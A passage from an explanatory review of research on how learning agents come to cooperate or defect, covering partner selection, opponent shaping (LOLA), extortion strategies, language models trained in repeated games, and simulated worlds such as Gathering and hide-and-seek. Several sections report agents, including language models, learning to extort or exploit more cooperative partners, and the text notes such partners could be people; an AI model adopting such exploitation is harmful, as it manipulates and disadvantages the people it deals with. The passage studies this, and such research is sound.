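One can also change whom the learners meet, rather than the learners themselves. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses a population of gradient learners without memory, each with its own probability of cooperating. Each agent updates its policy after a fixed number of rounds. After every round, a rule determines whether an agent keeps its partner or gets a new one at random. Under the out-for-tat rule, two agents stay together only if both have just cooperated.

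Consider two rounds. By cooperating in the first, an agent loses c. But it also gets a chance to keep its partner, and the partners it keeps are more cooperative than average, since they had to cooperate to stay. Russell and colleagues show that the expected improvement in the next partner's probability of cooperating equals the variance of that probability across the population. Cooperating in the second round costs another c and brings nothing, because the episode is over. Cooperation therefore pays when

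b × variance > 2c.

Suppose half the agents cooperate with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. The variance is 0.16, so the benefit must be more than 12.5 times the cost. If every agent cooperates with probability 0.5, the variance is zero and no benefit is large enough, because a new partner would be no different from the old one. The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so with two rounds the benefit must be more than eight times the cost. Russell and colleagues give four times as a necessary condition, but their formula implies eight. Longer episodes lower this threshold.

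The opposite rule, which keeps two agents together only if both have defected, works equally well over two rounds, because a defector risks getting stuck with another defector. But if agents always keep their partners or always change them, the average learning dynamics lead to pure defection from any starting population. The usual argument that repeated play supports cooperation doesn't apply here, because it depends on partners responding to what the agent does, and these partners have no memory.

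Under out-for-tat, the population in this average model becomes more cooperative but doesn't converge on full cooperation. The rule is part of the environment, so the result doesn't show whether selfish agents would learn to choose partners this way.

*Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024) places agents on a grid and gives each one two neural networks. One learns whether to cooperate or defect, and the other learns which of the agent's four neighbours to play with. Two neighbours play only if both agree. The agents learned to recognise defectors and preferred to play with cooperators, so agents with similar policies formed clusters.

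This is encouraging, but the setup made cooperation easier to learn. The training signal compared an agent's own results with the average payoff that the alternative action earned across the population, which an independent learner would not know. Cooperating with a defector also carried no penalty, since it earned 0, the same as mutual defection.

### Sparse networks

Agents may also have few partners because of their position in a network. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 deep Q-learners, which use a neural network in place of a table, on 300 different networks. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours for 100,000 rounds, and each saw its opponent's previous action.

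The agents defected more on densely connected networks. In networks with randomly placed links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection when the chance of a link between two agents was above 0.2, or about six neighbours each. In networks where a few agents have many links, mutual defection never made up more than 60 per cent of interactions if the average number of steps between agents was above 3, but often exceeded 80 per cent if it was below 2.5. Sparse networks tend to have long distances between agents, so it is hard to tell whether density or distance is responsible. Agents with few neighbours may defect less because they soon meet the same ones again, and their own behaviour affects how those neighbours treat them.

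Son and colleagues also let agents on a fully connected network learn to choose partners. When the agents could see an opponent's identity as well as its last action, mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent. Recognising individuals let defectors learn to find the agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. Longer records of past actions largely removed this effect, and mutual cooperation was above 50 per cent again when agents could see five or ten actions.

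### Reasons to care about the future

When its partner has no memory, even an agent that values future rewards has no reason to give up immediate reward for later gain. Geng and colleagues show that something other than the partner's memory, such as a shared environment, can provide that reason.

In one of their models, two agents play a donation game that can be in a good or a bad state, and cooperation brings a larger benefit in the good one. The next round is in the good state if both agents cooperate and in the bad state otherwise. The agents observe only the state, not each other's moves. Unconditional cooperation is stable if the discount factor is greater than the cost of cooperating divided by the difference between the two benefits. With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, the discount factor must be above one third. In the simulations, agents that started as defectors consistently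 learned to cooperate in both states.

Reputation can also sustain cooperation between strangers. Suppose agents always defect against anyone with a bad reputation, defecting gives an agent a bad reputation, and others see that reputation with probability s. Cooperating with agents who have a good reputation is then stable if γs is greater than c/b. If the benefit is five times the cost and γ is 0.9, others have to see the reputation in more than about 22 per cent of encounters. The agents in this model learn only how to treat partners with a good reputation, because the rule for treating the others is fixed.

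Cooperation is harder in larger groups. In a public goods game, the organiser multiplies all contributions by some factor and shares the result equally. If the factor is 3 and the group has four members, each member gets back only three quarters of its own contribution. Geng and colleagues again add a bad state, which each defector makes more likely and only unanimous cooperation can end. With a factor of 3 in the good state, 1.5 in the bad one and a discount factor of 0.9, full cooperation is stable under their formula in groups of up to four members (the exact threshold is 4.35).

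### Fast and slow learners

Wolfe and Plotkin varied how fast the agents learn. They simulated 2,500 gradient learners that all played one another and updated their policies at the same time. Each policy consisted of the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, which they call reciprocity, and the probability of cooperating after the partner defected, which they call forgiveness. The benefit of cooperation to the partner was twice the cost to the cooperator, and the starting policies were random.

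When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in permanent defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it ended close to generous tit-for-tat. This policy always cooperates after the other player cooperates and, with these payoffs, forgives about half of defections.

Cooperation fell at first in both populations. The random starting policies did not reward cooperation enough to make it worthwhile, so agents became less forgiving and less reciprocal, and the fastest learners soon defected almost all the time. The slow learners had barely changed by then. In a population that almost always defects, an agent rarely has the chance to return cooperation, so whether it would do so hardly affects its payoff. The slow learners therefore lost their forgiveness but kept much of their reciprocity. Some of them were reciprocal enough for others to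 gain by cooperating with them, and cooperation gradually recovered.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed. A population that had started with varied rates still became cooperative when they gave all its members the same low rate, while a population that had started with uniform rates still ended in defection when they introduced variation. Cooperation therefore depends on some agents learning slowly during the collapse. Varied rates also helped later. After random disturbances to generous tit-for-tat, populations with varied rates recovered full reciprocity in all 500 simulations, and populations with uniform rates recovered it in none.

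This result applies to populations and gives little reason to expect cooperation between just two agents. With ten agents, the outcomes were mixed. Small random disturbances to the updates could also lead a large population with uniform rates to cooperate, but an isolated pair with similar noise still ended in mutual defection. The agents also used the exact slope of their payoff against the whole population, which an independent learner would have to estimate from its own games.

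### Learners that never settle

Most of the learners described so far settle on fixed strategies, but others keep changing theirs, even in simple games. In matching pennies, agent 1 wins a point from agent 2 if both show the same side of a coin and loses a point to agent 2 if they don't. Let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 show heads. The slope of agent 1's expected payoff with respect to p is 4(q − ½), and the slope of agent 2's with respect to q is −4(p − ½).

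If agent 1 shows heads a little too often, agent 2 shifts towards tails. Agent 1 then follows it towards tails, agent 2 moves back towards heads, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time, but the agents circle around it. With steps of 0.1 times the slope, their distance from it grows by about 8 per cent per step, until one agent's probability of showing heads reaches 0 or 1.

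In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002), Sato, Akiyama and Farmer showed that two reinforcement learners playing rock-paper-scissors with strictly opposed interests can follow chaotic paths, in which tiny differences between starting policies grow until later policies are unpredictable in practice. Other starting policies in the same game lead to regular paths. The chaos does not require randomness, because it comes from the interaction between the fixed rules that the two learners follow.

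The one-number learners at the start of this section cannot cycle, because their slopes always point towards defection. Learners with richer policies can cycle even in a social dilemma. In another model by Geng and colleagues, agents learn which of many reactive policies to use, each defined by its chances of cooperating after cooperation and after defection. The agents start with a random mixture, then move to permanent defection, tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat. From there they cycle through unconditional cooperation and a policy that does the opposite of tit-for-tat. While they cycle, the rate of cooperation stays close to 100 per cent and the average payoff stays close to that of mutual cooperation.

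## Learners that take each other's learning into account

Unlike the independent learners in the previous section, a learning-aware agent considers how its behaviour changes what its partner learns, and chooses its behaviour partly for that effect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a learning rule called LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017).

### Steering the partner's next step

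A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take one ordinary gradient step, and it tries to maximise the payoff it will get after that step. Suppose agents 1 and 2 cooperate with probabilities p and q, and agent 2's step is η times its slope. Agent 1 then follows

(slope of its own payoff in p) + η × (slope of its own payoff in q) × (change in agent 2's slope per unit of p).

An independent learner uses only the first part. The rest, the shaping term, is positive if agent 1 benefits from its partner's cooperation and, by cooperating more, makes its partner's next step more cooperative.

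With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and agents without memory, the shaping term pushes agents further towards defection. Agent 1's payoff is 1 − p + 4q − pq, so it gains 4 − p per unit of q. The slope of agent 2's payoff with respect to q is −(1 + p), which falls by 1 per unit of p. The shaping term is therefore −η(4 − p), which is always negative. If both agents cooperate half the time and η is 0.1, agent 1's slope changes from −1.5 to −1.85, and it moves towards defection faster than an independent learner would. Defecting earns 2 extra points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so agent 1 makes defection more attractive to its partner when it cooperates.

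So with these payoffs, shaping can help only if the agents' strategies react to past moves. Take the donation game that Foerster and colleagues used, in which an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 2. (They also subtracted 2 from every payoff, which doesn't affect the learning.) Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability s after its partner has defected and s + r after its partner has cooperated, while agent 2 still cooperates with a single probability q. Without discounting, agent 2's slope is then 2r − 1, because cooperating gains it 2r points through agent 1's response and loses it 1. That slope rises by 2 per unit of r, and agent 1 gains 2 − r per unit of q. The shaping term for r is therefore 2η(2 − r), which is positive.

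Reciprocity also directly lowers agent 1's payoff by q per unit of r, because agent 1 cooperates more often. If r is 0 and q is 0.5, agent 1 becomes more reciprocal only if η is above 0.125. If its partner hardly ever cooperates, this loss is close to zero and a much smaller η is enough. The shaping term for s is zero because agent 2 receives that cooperation whatever it does, so the rule rewards reciprocity but not unconditional generosity.

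### LOLA's results

Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 points per round, while pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98. Mutual cooperation would have brought −1 and mutual defection −2. The LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat. When they had to estimate their gradients from play, their average fell only to −1.17.

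Shaping also ends the circling in matching pennies. If neither agent has a memory, agent 1's shaping term in that game is −16η(p − ½), which moves it towards showing heads half the time. With η and the agents' own step sizes both set to 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 7 per cent per step instead of growing. The LOLA agents in the experiments, which had a memory, also settled at the equilibrium.

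A selfish agent would have a reason to adopt this rule. The table gives an agent's average payoff per round in the donation game, according to how it and its partner learn:

| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent learns independently | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| Agent uses LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent gains by switching to LOLA whatever its partner does. An independent learner also does better with a LOLA partner than with another independent learner, although it scores lower than the LOLA partner. An agent that went one level further and assumed a LOLA partner got −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, worse than the −1.04 that an ordinary LOLA agent got, so these tests showed no sign of an arms race. However, Foerster and colleagues compared only gradient-based rules, and they expected that other methods might be able to exploit LOLA.

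LOLA agents also played a more complex game, the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Each coin is worth 1 point to whoever takes it, but if an agent takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Independent learners took every coin they could reach, which yields 0 points on average. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour.

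This result depends on the generous assumption that LOLA agents can read the numbers that define each other's policies. When they had to infer the partner's policy from its moves, the figure fell to about 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent that agents would get by collecting indiscriminately.

The rule also contradicts itself when both agents use it, because each wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape its partner without having to adapt to being shaped. The shaping term can even push the agents away from a point where independent learners would stably settle. Having both agents assume a LOLA partner doesn't fix this, because neither is then a plain LOLA learner. It is therefore a little odd that LOLA agents cooperate at all, and later researchers found an explanation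 that involves extortion.

### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma who remembers only the previous round can force a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does (*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*). A player can use this to demand an unequal share. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* describes an extortionate strategy by a factor χ, the number of points the extortioner's long-run payoff rises whenever the partner's rises by 1.

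With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and χ = 3, one such strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

- 11/13 after both players cooperated
- 1/2 after the extortioner cooperated and its partner defected
- 7/26 after the extortioner defected and its partner cooperated
- 0 after both defected

Against partners that cooperate with a fixed probability, the average payoffs per round are:

| Partner's probability of cooperating | Partner's payoff | Extortioner's payoff |
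|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 3.73 |

In each row, the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times its partner's. The partner earns more the more it cooperates, so a gradient learner in that position will move towards full cooperation. There it earns 1.91 points, while the extortioner earns more than 3. The learner's score is well below the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, but above the 1 it would get by refusing to cooperate.

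Two extortioners do badly against each other. Neither gain can be three times the other unless both are zero, so both players get 1.

People give in to extortion too, at least under some conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that, in laboratory games between people and computer players, an extortionate strategy earned more than a generous one when the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

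### From extortion to cooperation

A LOLA agent has to calculate how its partner will learn, but the agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) can observe that learning as it happens, so they need no access to the partner's policy or learning rule. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, a learning-aware agent's memory covers 20 episodes of 10 rounds each, and its partner, an independent learner, updates its policy after every episode. The learning-aware agent maximises its total payoff over all 20 episodes, so it can learn by trial and error which behaviour makes a partner more cooperative later.

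Whether this works depends on how the learning-aware agent weighs the current game against the later effects of changing the independent learner's policy. The independent learner averages over 16 parallel games before each update, so one action in one game has little influence on that update, but the updated policy then affects all 16 games. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives the current game 16 times too much weight relative to those later effects. When Meulemans and colleagues used it to train the same network, the whole group ended up defecting.

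To explain why learning-aware agents cooperate, they analysed a simpler version with exact gradients and found three steps.

1. A learning-aware agent that trains only against independent learners becomes an extortioner, even if it starts by almost always defecting. The policies that the agents learned closely fit Press and Dyson's formula.
2. When two of these extortioners then train against each other, both become cooperative. Each has a policy that makes cooperation pay for its partner, and each is now also a learner on the receiving end of such a policy.
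3. An agent that trains against both kinds of partner from the start gets both pressures at once. Independent learners give it a reason to leave mutual defection, and other learning-aware agents give it a reason to abandon extortion. Mixed groups of this kind learned to cooperate.

Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Their partners didn't update between episodes, so the agents couldn't learn that rewarding cooperation makes a partner more cooperative. In a group that also includes independent learners, permanent defection isn't an equilibrium, because an agent gains by rewarding those learners when they cooperate. Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium there either, because some other policies shape independent learners faster. The agents that moved away from tit-for-tat still cooperated fully with each other.

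This also explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent simulates its partner taking a learning step, starting from the partner's current policy. After one or two steps the simulated partner still resembles another LOLA agent, so both pressures act on the agent. Meulemans and colleagues tested this by letting LOLA agents look up to 20 steps ahead. By then the simulated partner has become a pliable independent learner, and the LOLA agents' payoffs fell. When a new independent learner trained against one of these policies, it ended up cooperating on unfair terms, which shows that the LOLA agents were trying to extort each other rather than simply defecting. Mutual extortion gives the poor payoffs that the arithmetic above predicts. LOLA's mistake about its partner therefore does less harm when the agent doesn't look very far ahead.

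The researchers also tried a small game in which two agents collect apples beside a river. Apples grow faster if someone cleans the river, but cleaning earns an agent nothing directly, and each agent can freeze the other for a few moments. When paired with each other, learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less than agents trained by the older methods did. When paired with an independent learner, they left it most of the cleaning. Although exploited in this way, the independent learner still earned more than it did with agents trained by the older methods.

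### Cooperation from ordinary training

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed most of this machinery. (Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the three writers of the present-day proposal in the second section, co-wrote both studies.) The new agents have no memory from one episode to the next and no special learning rule for shaping others. The researchers instead changed whom the agents meet.

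Each episode is a donation game of 100 rounds with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. A learning agent plays half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. It isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it must work this out from the earlier rounds of the episode, all of which it can remember.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard form of reinforcement learning, with each agent learning independently. The second was their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI), which gives each agent a small neural network that predicts the next moves and payoffs. Before choosing an action, a PPI agent uses this network to simulate the following 15 rounds, then shifts its choice slightly towards the action with the better simulated result.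 After each batch of games, the network trains again on all the games so far, including the agent's improved play.

Under both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other, on average over 10 random seeds. They ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the fixed strategies, and also when the researchers kept the fixed strategies but the agents knew from the start of each episode whom they were facing.

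In the second failure, giving an agent more information about its partner destroyed cooperation, although such information would normally help the agent. An agent that already knows its partner doesn't need to adapt during the episode, which leaves its partner no adaptation to shape. The agents in the successful runs adapt quickly within an episode and slowly through changes to their weights. Each is both an independent learner and a learning-aware agent, in the terms of Meulemans and colleagues.

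Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies, then had it play particular ones. Against each one, it used in-context learning to move to the best reply within a single episode.

Next they froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent by responding selectively to its moves, which led it to adapt towards cooperation on unfair terms. The PPI extortioner took the larger share, but it earned only about 0.9 per round, slightly less than the 1 from mutual cooperation. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25, but its play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complicated trick that worked against that particular opponent, so the PPI result is the cleaner example of extortion.

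Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. The PPI agents became more cooperative during each episode, and training then made the change permanent. The A2C agents also became more cooperative at first, but some pairs later went back to defecting, depending on the random seed. The step from extortion to cooperation therefore seems less reliable with A2C, the standard method, when the agents no longer meet a mixture of partners.

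Records from early in the full experiment fit the same account. The agents tried to extort each other in the opening rounds and cooperated more afterwards. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not reciprocate, so they had learned to cooperate with partners that respond, rather than with every partner.

Every game lasts exactly 100 rounds, so an agent that remembers the whole episode could in principle count them. Cooperation should then unravel from the last round backwards, for the reason given in the first section. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds are enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. That is reasonable for these networks, but a more capable agent might learn to defect near the end, and its partner might learn to anticipate this.

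All these games also have only two players at a time, even when the agents come from a larger pool. Foerster and colleagues point out that LOLA's derivation works for any number of agents. However, an agent may have less influence over each of the others in a larger group. When an agent in a pair stops cooperating, it punishes only the partner that defected. In a public goods game with ten members, it also punishes the other eight, and the defector loses only a small part of its income.

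### The exploited partners

Every version of this route to cooperation requires agents that can be exploited. Meulemans and colleagues state that full cooperation among their far-sighted agents depended on the presence of short-sighted ones. Their learning-aware agents played three quarters of their training games against independent learners, and continued to extort them after learning to cooperate with each other. In the experiment by Weis and colleagues, the exploited agents were fixed strategies, each a list of five probabilities. Exploiting these harms no one, but outside the laboratory the slower learner may be an older program or a person.

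The experimenters also chose the mixture of partners. Random fixed strategies are useful because an agent earns more reward if it works out which kind of partner it is facing. Agents in a market or on a website will meet whatever partners are there, and if nearly all of those are copies of one capable model, their situation will be more like the experiments that ended in defection.

### Shaping between language models

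Two groups have tried to train language models to take other agents' learning into account. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The model received a description of the game and the previous moves, and output a single token as its action. When two copies learned independently in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they converged on mutual defection.

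The researchers then turned one copy into a shaper. The independent learner updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds, and the shaper updated its weights only after every five episodes. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of each combination of moves, such as the number of rounds in which both had cooperated. These counts were its only evidence of how its partner was changing, but it still steered its partner into exploitable behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken, a game in which each player does best by going straight while the other swerves.

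In two games where the players' interests overlap more, the stag hunt and a modified prisoner's dilemma, shaping instead improved the joint result. Shaping can thus serve either purpose, depending on the payoffs. The experiments in the prisoner's dilemma used a language model and reproduced only the first of Meulemans and colleagues' three steps, because only one of the two agents was a shaper.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) aimed for cooperation that can withstand exploitation. They first trained several open language models with ordinary reinforcement learning in three two-player games, and all of them became greedy. The models, already trained on a large amount of human writing, started with some cooperative habits, but the reinforcement learning removed them. The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a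 much more capable OpenAI model that was too cooperative at its low reasoning setting.

In one of the games, two agents divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. Suppose there is one hat, worth 10 points to A and 1 to B, and one book, worth 1 to A and 10 to B. Each agent can claim any of the items, and they split equally the value of any item both claim. If each claims only its favourite, both get 10. If both claim everything, both get 5.5. If A claims everything and B claims only the book, A gets 10.5 and B gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that defects against a cooperator gains half a point, while the cooperator loses 5.

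LOLA was not a practical option for these models, because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of weights. Piche and colleagues used a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. It relies on advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the agent's average result in that situation. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

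own advantage now + weight × (partner's advantage now) × (sum of own recent advantages)

Suppose an action lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, and the weight is 0.5. If the agent has recently done well, with a sum of 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, and training makes the action more likely. If it has recently done badly, with a sum of −2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × (−2) = −4, and training makes the action less likely. The agent therefore learns to help its partner only when the agent itself has recently done well.

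The trained models earned higher joint payoffs in all three games than models with ordinary training. When a greedy learner trained against a fixed copy of one of them, it failed to exploit the copy and became more cooperative. This is the best answer so far to the worry about exploitation, since the shaping led the learner to an outcome that was good for both. But this rule comes much closer than LOLA to building in reciprocity. Training also requires information about both agents' rewards, which competing companies would probably not share, although the finished model can play without it.

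Weis and colleagues argue that their simpler recipe should scale to language models, because these already learn in context and have trained on very varied material. Those two properties are not enough, since Piche and colleagues' models had both and still became greedy under ordinary reinforcement learning. This does not refute the recipe, because Piche and colleagues' training method pairs a model with current and earlier versions of itself, while cooperation in the small-network experiments depended on unfamiliar, unlabelled partners.

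## Agents that gather, hunt and hide in simulated worlds

In most of the games described so far, an agent cooperates by choosing an action labelled "cooperate". *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses small simulated worlds that have no such action. The agents have to learn by trial and error how to cooperate or defect and which of the two earns more reward, and each sees only the part of the world around it. Leibo and colleagues call such a game a sequential social dilemma.

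### Which behaviour is harder to learn

In one of these games, Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed time. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition.

Each agent learned independently, using a deep Q-network to choose among eight actions. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often an agent fired its beam while both agents were in play. They varied how long apples took to grow back and how long an agent stayed out of play after being hit. After 40 million steps of training, the agents mostly left each other alone where apples were plentiful. They were more aggressive where apples were scarce and where a hit removed the rival for longer.

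The agents may be peaceful without cooperating. If apples grow back faster than one agent can collect them, an agent gains nothing by removing its rival, so it gives up nothing by not firing. To find out which versions of the game were social dilemmas, the researchers took peaceful policies from worlds with many apples and aggressive policies from worlds with few, played them against each other in every combination and averaged the scores. This gave a payoff table like the one in the first section. Most of the social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent with an aggressive rival never gets.

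In the other game, Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a third player, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is higher if both are there. Leibo and colleagues measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture. This average rose when they increased the reward for a joint capture or the distance within which a wolf counted as present. The wolves cooperated either by meeting first and hunting together, or by one finding the prey and waiting for the other.

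Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Some versions of Wolfpack also produced prisoner's dilemmas, so the payoff tables alone don't explain the difference. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes skill, while an agent can collect apples and mostly ignore the other. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy and hunting together requires coordination. A larger network helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game, and in Gathering, Leibo and colleagues found this at every level of scarcity they tried. Whether more capable learners are more cooperative therefore depends on what cooperation requires in the situation.

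More patient agents defected more readily in both games, although the formula in the first section makes patience a condition for cooperation. In Gathering, this is probably because firing the beam takes time now and brings extra apples only later. Suppose an agent gives up one apple to take aim and gains two apples ten steps later. Those two apples are worth 0.70 apples now with a discount factor of 0.9 and 1.81 with a discount factor of 0.99, so only the more patient agent gains by aiming. The formula also assumed a partner that remembers and punishes defection, whereas these networks receive only the current view.

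### A commons that fighting preserves

Several of the same researchers then put twelve agents in one orchard where apples grow back only near other apples (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*). In each step, the chance that a new apple grows in an empty spot is zero if there are no apples within two squares, 1 per cent if there are one or two, 5 per cent if there are three or four, and 10 per cent if there are more. If the agents pick an area bare, it therefore stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. The agents again have a beam, which removes any agent it hits for 25 steps.

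A single agent in a small orchard learned to harvest sustainably, so the learning method can cope with slow regrowth. The difficulty comes from sharing the orchard. Suppose leaving one apple on the tree leads to six more later. A lone agent gets all six, but if twelve agents share them equally, the agent that left the apple gets only half an apple in return.

Rewards alone don't reveal what is happening in such a group, so Perolat and colleagues used four measures:

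- Efficiency is the total number of apples the group collects per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If two agents collect 30 and 10 apples, it is 0.75.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over the whole episode gives about 500, and a steady harvest that ends halfway through gives about 250.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, which is twelve if nobody gets hit.

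Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents got better at finding apples and learned not to use the beam, because it didn't benefit them while apples were plentiful. They then became so good at harvesting that, between about episode 900 and episode 1,500, they stripped the orchard in every episode, in one recording by about step 500. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they moved at random. After that, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually slightly exceeded their original levels.

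The agents didn't recover by learning restraint. Once apples were scarce, it paid to remove a rival, and the agents learned to fire more and more often, even when apples were less scarce. If each agent gets hit ten times in an episode, it is out for 250 of the 1,000 steps, so on average only nine of the twelve are harvesting. Fighting kept the effective population small enough for the apples to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the orchard fared much worse. A sustainable harvest can therefore be a by-product of conflict, and anyone who looked only at the number of apples would have mistaken it for cooperation. (A later section describes how language models manage a similar commons.)

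The researchers also gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to keep the others out of one part of the map, where it maintained a healthy stock of apples, while the others generally used up the apples in the area left to them. The armed agent earned more than the others and roamed less.

When all twelve agents had the beam and walls divided the map into regions with a single entrance, the agents that first learned to defend a region took most of the apples. This advantage faded with time if the regions were equally productive, but lasted if one was richer than the others. On maps with more entrances or no walls, the first agents to learn this had no such advantage.

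Analysis of the trained policies shows that the commons was still a social dilemma after the recovery. After 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more with a policy that used the beam than with one that didn't, whatever the other agents did, so in equilibrium every agent fires. But the group earned most when seven agents did not fire.

### Penalties for inequality

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) changed the agents' rewards instead of the world. They used two games with five agents each. Harvest resembles the apple commons, but the apples regrow even more slowly. Cleanup resembles the river game in the previous section, but it is larger and the apples grow in a field away from the river. Each episode starts with so much waste in the river that no apples grow until someone cleans it. In both games, an agent can give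 up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues then added two penalties to an agent's reward, taken from a model of how people respond to unfairness. With N agents, agent i's reward becomes

own reward − α/(N − 1) × (sum of the amounts by which others are ahead) − β/(N − 1) × (sum of the amounts by which others are behind).

The researchers compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt. Their strongest results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05. At those values, an agent loses 5 points if each of the other four is one point ahead of it, and 0.05 if each is one point behind. Because agents eat apples at different moments, the comparison uses running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. Every agent can see everyone's total.

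Agents with the guilt term solved Cleanup. In groups of five such agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned far more than selfish learners did. This is a modest case of specialisation, which a later section follows in populations under pressure. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty fastest by cleaning, because that grows apples for the others. But most of the group has to consist of such agents. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", the same weakness that unconditional cooperators had in the simpler games.

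Envy didn't help in Cleanup, because fining an idle agent doesn't directly make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest it worked even when only one of the five agents had the envy term. A rival that is 10 points ahead gives that agent a penalty of 12.5, which it can remove by giving up 1 point to fine the rival. The agent learned to fine those that harvested too fast, which made overharvesting unprofitable, and the apples lasted. The group collected many more apples, but each fine destroys 51 points in total, so much of the apples' value was lost. Counting apples would therefore again overstate how well the group did.

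The penalties seem to help largely because they come early. Taking too many apples earns an agent an immediate reward, but the damage shows up much later, when the agent can hardly connect it with the cause. A penalty for inequality arrives at about the same time as the selfish act. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

Nobody rewarded these agents for cleaning or sparing apples, so they had to discover how to cooperate. But their designers tied their rewards to how well the others did, unlike in Gathering and the apple commons. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether selfish agents would learn to cooperate.

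### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

Hide-and-seek involves both cooperation and conflict. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, two ramps and up to nine boxes. Agents can grab the boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers can't move for the first 40 per cent. After that, each hider gets 1 point per step if all hiders are out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker sees any of them, while each seeker gets the opposite score.

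Nothing in the reward mentions boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both. Each new strategy by one team made the other team's policy inadequate:

| New behaviour | Episodes of training so far |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | from the start |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | about 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | about 100 million |
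| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | about 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | about 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | after that |

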